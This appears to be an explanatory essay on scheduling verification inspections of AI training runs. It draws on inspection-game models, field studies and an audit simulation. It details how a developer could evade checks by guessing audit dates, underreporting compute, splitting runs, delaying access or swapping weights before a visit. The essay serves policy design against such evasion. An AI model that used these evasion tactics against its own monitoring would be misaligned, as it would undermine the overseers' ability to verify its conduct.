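Suppose a developer could train on banned data in either half of the 100-day run. The verifier can inspect only once, and the inspection shows only what the chips are doing at the time. The violation is worth $100 million to the developer in the first half and $300 million in the second, when the banned data helps more. If the verifier catches it, the developer ends up $500 million worse off than if it had complied.

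If the developer knows the date, it simply violates in the other half. Now suppose the verifier inspects the second half with probability q and keeps its choice secret. The developer's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

first half: 100q − 500(1 − q)

second half: 300(1 − q) − 500q

The developer would lose on average by violating in either half if q, the probability that the verifier checks the second half, is between 0.375 and about 0.83. A verifier that chose the second half 60% of the time would deter the violation completely with a single inspection, which isn't enough when the developer knows the date. But if the developer lost less than about $173 million when caught (the square root of 100 × 300), secrecy wouldn't be enough either, because the developer could gain on average from violating in at least one half, whatever the value of q.

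The result also depends on the evidence disappearing. If the developer must keep logs it can't alter, the verifier can announce the date of the check, as long as the developer can't predict which moments will be logged. Shavit's design meets this last condition.

### Playing for time

A violation may do more harm the longer it lasts, even if the verifier is sure to find it eventually. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses this problem as a game between an inspector and the operator of a facility. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets out the model and applies related ones to nuclear safeguards.

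A thorough check takes place at the beginning and end of a period of T days, and the final one finds any violation. In between, the inspector makes k shorter visits, each of which finds an existing violation with probability p. The operator can start violating at the beginning or right after any visit, or it can comply throughout. If it violates and the inspector finds out after Δt days, the results are

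operator: d × Δt − b

inspector: −a × Δt

Here d is the operator's daily gain, b is its penalty, and a is the daily harm. False alarms also cost both sides something.

With one perfect visit in 100 days, the best date is day 50. An operator that starts violating the rules on day 0 then has 50 days before the inspector catches it, and one that waits until the inspector has left has the remaining 50 days. Drawing the date at random doesn't help. If the average date is day 60, an operator that starts immediately gets 60 days on average. If the average date is day 40, an operator that waits until after the visit gets 60 days on average. The inspector can therefore announce day 50 without losing anything.

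Without false alarms, the best dates for several visits are evenly spaced, and the expected delay is

T / (1 + kp)

Two perfect visits, on days 33 and 67, reduce the delay to 33 days. If each visit finds half of violations, the best dates are days 25 and 50, and the expected delay is 50 days, the same as with one perfect visit. The operator complies if the penalty is greater than its daily gain multiplied by the expected delay. If it gains $10 million a day, the penalty must exceed $500 million with one perfect visit, or $333 million with two.

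False alarms barely change these figures. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, added them to the case with two visits. Suppose each visit finds half of violations and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which costs the operator $49 million, as the three-day pause did in the invented case. By their formulas, the necessary penalty rises from $500 million to about $503 million, and the first visit should come about five hours earlier. They also found that an inspector does equally well whether it fixes both dates in advance or chooses the second after the first visit.

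These results assume that the operator notices each visit. If it can't detect an inspection, such as a hidden sensor reading, it can't wait for the inspection to pass before it violates. Avenhaus and Krieger discuss an earlier model of this kind by Diamond. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends it, for a single inspection, to allow for inspection errors. With one perfect hidden inspection in 100 days, the inspector should draw the date at random from days 0 to 63, with later days more likely. The operator can then expect at most 37 days (100/e) between violation and detection. At $10 million a day, a penalty of $368 million is enough to deter a violation, so one hidden inspection works nearly as well as two visible ones.

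The verifier can also announce the date but keep the place secret. Avenhaus and Krieger find this to be a sound strategy when there are several facilities. If a developer could violate at any of four data centres and the verifier had two perfect visits, the best dates would be about days 17 and 33, with the site chosen at random each time. The expected delay would still be 67 days, so keeping the place secret doesn't make up for having too few visits.

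### When there is a deadline for detection

The harm from breaking many training rules comes mainly once the model is finished, rather than growing steadily from the first day. Avenhaus and Krieger treat games with a critical detection time separately from those in which each day of delay in detection matters.

In the earlier example, a violation took 60 days to benefit the developer, and the verifier needed 21 days to analyse its findings and respond. The verifier therefore had to visit within 39 days of the start of the violation. Suppose the developer starts a violation right after a visit. The table compares evenly spaced dates that the developer knows with secret dates drawn so that a visit is equally likely on every day.

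| Average time between visits | Visit comes in time, known dates | Visit comes in time, random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 33 days | 100% | 70% |
| 50 days | 0% | 55% |
| 100 days | 0% | 32% |

For a rule with a deadline, the choice between known and random dates depends largely on the verifier's budget. A verifier that can visit more often than every 39 days should use regular dates, because random ones sometimes leave long gaps. One that can't should keep the dates secret.

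### Why economists sometimes favour known dates

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) considers a regulator that wants to learn a firm's quality and give the firm an incentive to maintain it. The firm cares about its reputation, which depends on inspection results. The firm's quality changes over time, partly by chance, even if it makes a full effort.

A regulator that cares only about incentives should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, so that the firm never has a period in which it can safely make less effort. A regulator that mainly wants information should inspect at regular intervals, because shortly after an inspection it still has a good idea of the firm's quality and would learn little from another visit. Varas and colleagues find that a regulator with both aims should leave firms alone for a fixed period after each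 inspection, then inspect some of them immediately and the rest at random times.

This distinction is useful for training runs because verifiers also have both aims. Checks on a compute cap mainly give the developer an incentive to comply, since it already knows whether it is complying. Dangerous capabilities may surprise the developer too, so the verifier needs to test for them regularly even if it trusts the developer completely. But verifiers can't rely on the model to decide how often to check a training run, because it leaves out fines and assumes that the firm wants a good reputation. A state in a race for AI may care much less about its reputation.

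Known dates can also work better when violating makes a project last longer. Suppose a compliant project has a 1% chance of finishing each day, while a violating one never finishes on its own. The verifier could either check on day 60 or pick day 30 or day 90 with equal probability. Either way, it is certain to find a violating project still running. But a compliant project has a 55% chance of still running on day 60, compared with an average of 57% for the two random dates. The fixed date therefore requires slightly fewer inspections for the same effect.

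The advantage reverses if a violation makes an accident likely and the accident ends the project. With a 1% chance of an accident each day, a verifier that comes on day 60 has a 55% chance of arriving before an accident, and one that chooses randomly between the two dates has a 57% chance. The verifier needs some chance of coming early, because a developer has little reason to fear a distant inspection if its project may not survive until then. It would also need more than two possible dates, because a developer that saw no inspector on day 30 would otherwise know it was safe until day 90.

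Breaking the compute cap resembles the first case. If the developer had falsely declared a 38-day run, an announced visit on day 45 would reveal that its chips were still training. Relaxing security during the run resembles the second case, since a serious incident could force the developer to stop.

A verifier that uses random dates must stick to them. Anyone can see when it has missed a published date, but if it skips a random visit to save money or avoid a dispute, it can claim that no visit was due. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspector that relies partly on a firm's voluntary disclosure. The best arrangement in the model is periodic inspections that are suspended while the firm reports that it isn't complying. Random inspections would be better in the model if the inspector could commit to them.

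Cryptography offers a partial solution. Before the run, the verifier could draw its dates and publish a fingerprint computed from the dates and a long random number, then reveal both afterwards. Without the random number, a developer could find the dates by computing the fingerprint of every combination, since there are only about 3.9 million ways to choose four days out of 100.

### Fish markets and nursing homes

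Field evidence supports the concern that people adapt to a predictable schedule. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) compared ways of enforcing rules against selling hake, a fish. Inspectors visited some areas on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and how often they visited also varied by area. People posing as customers then checked what the vendors were selling.

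Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when inspectors visited frequently and predictably as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* attributes this to vendors learning the most about when inspectors will come from frequent visits on a regular schedule. Vendors also froze fish, another way around enforcement, more often under predictable monitoring. The rate of freezing rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

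Inspections of US nursing homes are usually unannounced but still follow a predictable pattern. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi) reports that homes make less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approaches. Patient survival rises and falls with effort, so the change probably affects the quality of care and not just the paperwork. The data cover staffing, care and health outcomes, but they come from observing homes under the existing system, not from assigning them to different inspection schedules.

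A verifier of AI training should not assume that an unannounced visit will surprise the developer. If the verifier usually inspects about every six months, the developer can work out when a visit is unlikely without seeing the schedule.

The comparison is weaker on how people can prepare for an inspection. A vendor can hide fish in minutes, and a nursing home can add staff for a few weeks. A developer could replace the weights on its chips or change the description of a job before a visit, but it can't hide months of past computation if the records are secure. Predictable dates are therefore riskiest for rules about current conduct, such as keeping AI agents isolated from the internet.

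### A simulation of audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, tested audit schedules in a simulation. A company reports a measurement in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The auditor compares the report with the true value in the rounds that it audits. It raises an alarm if the gap is greater than

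1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

where m is the reported value, between 0 and 1, and n is the number of cases behind the report. A report on fewer cases therefore has a wider margin for error.

The three basic schedules were a single audit, an audit every third round, and four audits in randomly chosen rounds. The company knew all the dates in advance, even the random ones. The table shows the average round in which the auditor caught the company, over 30 simulations. Burnat and Davidson number the rounds from 0 to 11, and 12 means the auditor never caught the company.

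| What the company does | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always overstates by five percentage points | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Reports the best of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Reports figures from two rounds earlier | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Overstates only in rounds without an audit | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Overstates and reports on a tenth of the cases | 12 | 12 | 12 |

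The fourth row shows the value of keeping audit dates secret. A company that knows the dates can report honestly whenever the auditor is looking, so random dates don't help if the auditor publishes them. Increasing the number of audits after a suspicious result didn't help either, because the company was honest in the first scheduled audits and the auditor never became suspicious.

When the random dates were secret, the auditor caught the company in all 30 simulations. On average, a company that always overstated was caught in round 1.3, and one that guessed the dates and was honest in those rounds was caught in round 2.1. Guessing was unlikely to work, since a company that picks four rounds out of 12 has a one in 495 chance of matching the real schedule.

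Secret dates wouldn't solve the problem in the last row, where the company reported on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widened the margin of error from about three percentage points to nearly ten, enough to hide the overstatement in every round. With a required minimum of 500 cases, the first audit caught it. The equivalent for a training run might be a minimum number of checkpoints or logs, because a surprise check achieves little if the developer can provide too little evidence to test.

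More audits also meant more false alarms. With four audits, an honest company with random errors in its reports faced at least one false alarm in about 17% to 20% of simulations. A stricter standard of proof reduced this to 6.5% or less, but with audits every third round, the company that chose its best estimate was detected in round 4.2 instead of round 2.7.

Burnat and Davidson chose their simulation's settings so that the different kinds of manipulation would work, and the simulated companies neither gain from cheating nor face a penalty for it. The simulation therefore shows which schedules can fail, but not how often real companies would exploit them. It also models repeated reports about a system in use, whereas a developer may have only one or two large training runs a year.

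### What changes with few, long and expensive runs

Random inspections work well on average, but that is less reassuring when there are few runs. If a verifier has a 2% chance of visiting on each day of a 100-day run, it will make an average of two visits, but there is a 13% chance that it will make none. A restaurant inspector can accept that some kitchens will go a long time without a visit, but a verifier trying to prevent one catastrophic model probably can't accept that chance of missing a run entirely.

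The verifier could instead pick one secret date in each quarter of the 100-day run. This guarantees four visits, though two consecutive visits could be almost 50 days apart. A developer visited on day 26 would also know that no other visit would come before day 51. The verifier could reduce this problem by keeping a small chance of a second visit in the same quarter.

Long violations are easier to catch on a known date than short ones. A developer can't fit 60 days of illegal training between two visits a month apart. It could stop before a visit and resume afterwards, though this would delay the run. But as calculated earlier, a developer with 100,000 chips could secretly add 5% of the cap using only 1.4% of its chip time, and it could do that work between visits. The verifier would need random checks or continuous records to find it.

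High costs are a reason to tell the developer the date in advance, because it can then prepare a checkpoint and combine the visit with planned maintenance. A surprise visit may leave expensive chips idle. Hidden sampling of records avoids this expense and keeps the developer from preparing for the check, but the equipment has to be installed before the run.

### Dates, random visits and compute triggers

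A verifier could also schedule checks by how much compute the developer has used. Varas and colleagues mention a similar rule in aviation, where US aircraft undergo inspection every 400 to 600 flight hours. The AI companies' own testing policies worked in much the same way, with a test each time a model's effective compute doubled or quadrupled.

In the 100-day run, a check at 90% of the compute cap would fall on day 36. If the developer halved its training speed, the check would move to day 72 but would still come at 90% of the cap. Slowing down therefore doesn't help a violator get past the check, though it might if the check were set for a calendar date. The developer can also predict when the run will reach a compute trigger and have its records ready.

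The weakness is that the timing of the check depends on an accurate count of compute. If the developer underreported its compute by 20%, its reported total would reach 90% of the cap only on day 45, five days after the real total had passed the cap. The developer could also divide the work into three declared runs of about 0.83 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, none of which would trigger a check. The verifier would therefore have to add up all the training that went into each model, including any earlier runs the model builds on.

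Calendar dates don't require a count, but the developer can plan around them. If visits were 91 days apart, a developer could use about 80,000 chips instead of 72,000 and finish the same run in 90 days. Dates should therefore be set from the start of the run, although a developer might then dispute when the run began. The developer could also ask for a postponement because of a hardware failure or a security incident, and either might be genuine.

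A developer can't plan around a date it doesn't know, but it can still delay an inspector who has arrived. It might say that the site is unsafe, that the right staff are away or that the records need sorting. Even a day's delay could be enough to replace the weights on the chips. The developer might also learn of the visit in advance from travel bookings or requests for site access.

| When the check comes | How the developer could put it off | What the verifier could do |
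|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Finish between visits or ask for a postponement | Count from the start of the run and limit postponements |
| Random date | Learn of the visit early or delay access | Sample records automatically and set a time limit for access |
| Compute trigger | Report too little compute or divide the run | Measure chip use independently and add up related runs |

A check could also come when the run reaches 90% of the compute cap or day 45, whichever is first. A developer that underreported its compute would still face a visit on day 45, and one that ran faster than planned would face it sooner. Random visits between scheduled checks would make it harder to hide a short violation.

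None of these schedules works if the developer can postpone the check without consequence. The verifier could refuse to renew the chip licences, or keep the finished model locked, until the check is complete. The agreement would also need a deadline for the verifier, which could otherwise hold back a rival by arriving late.
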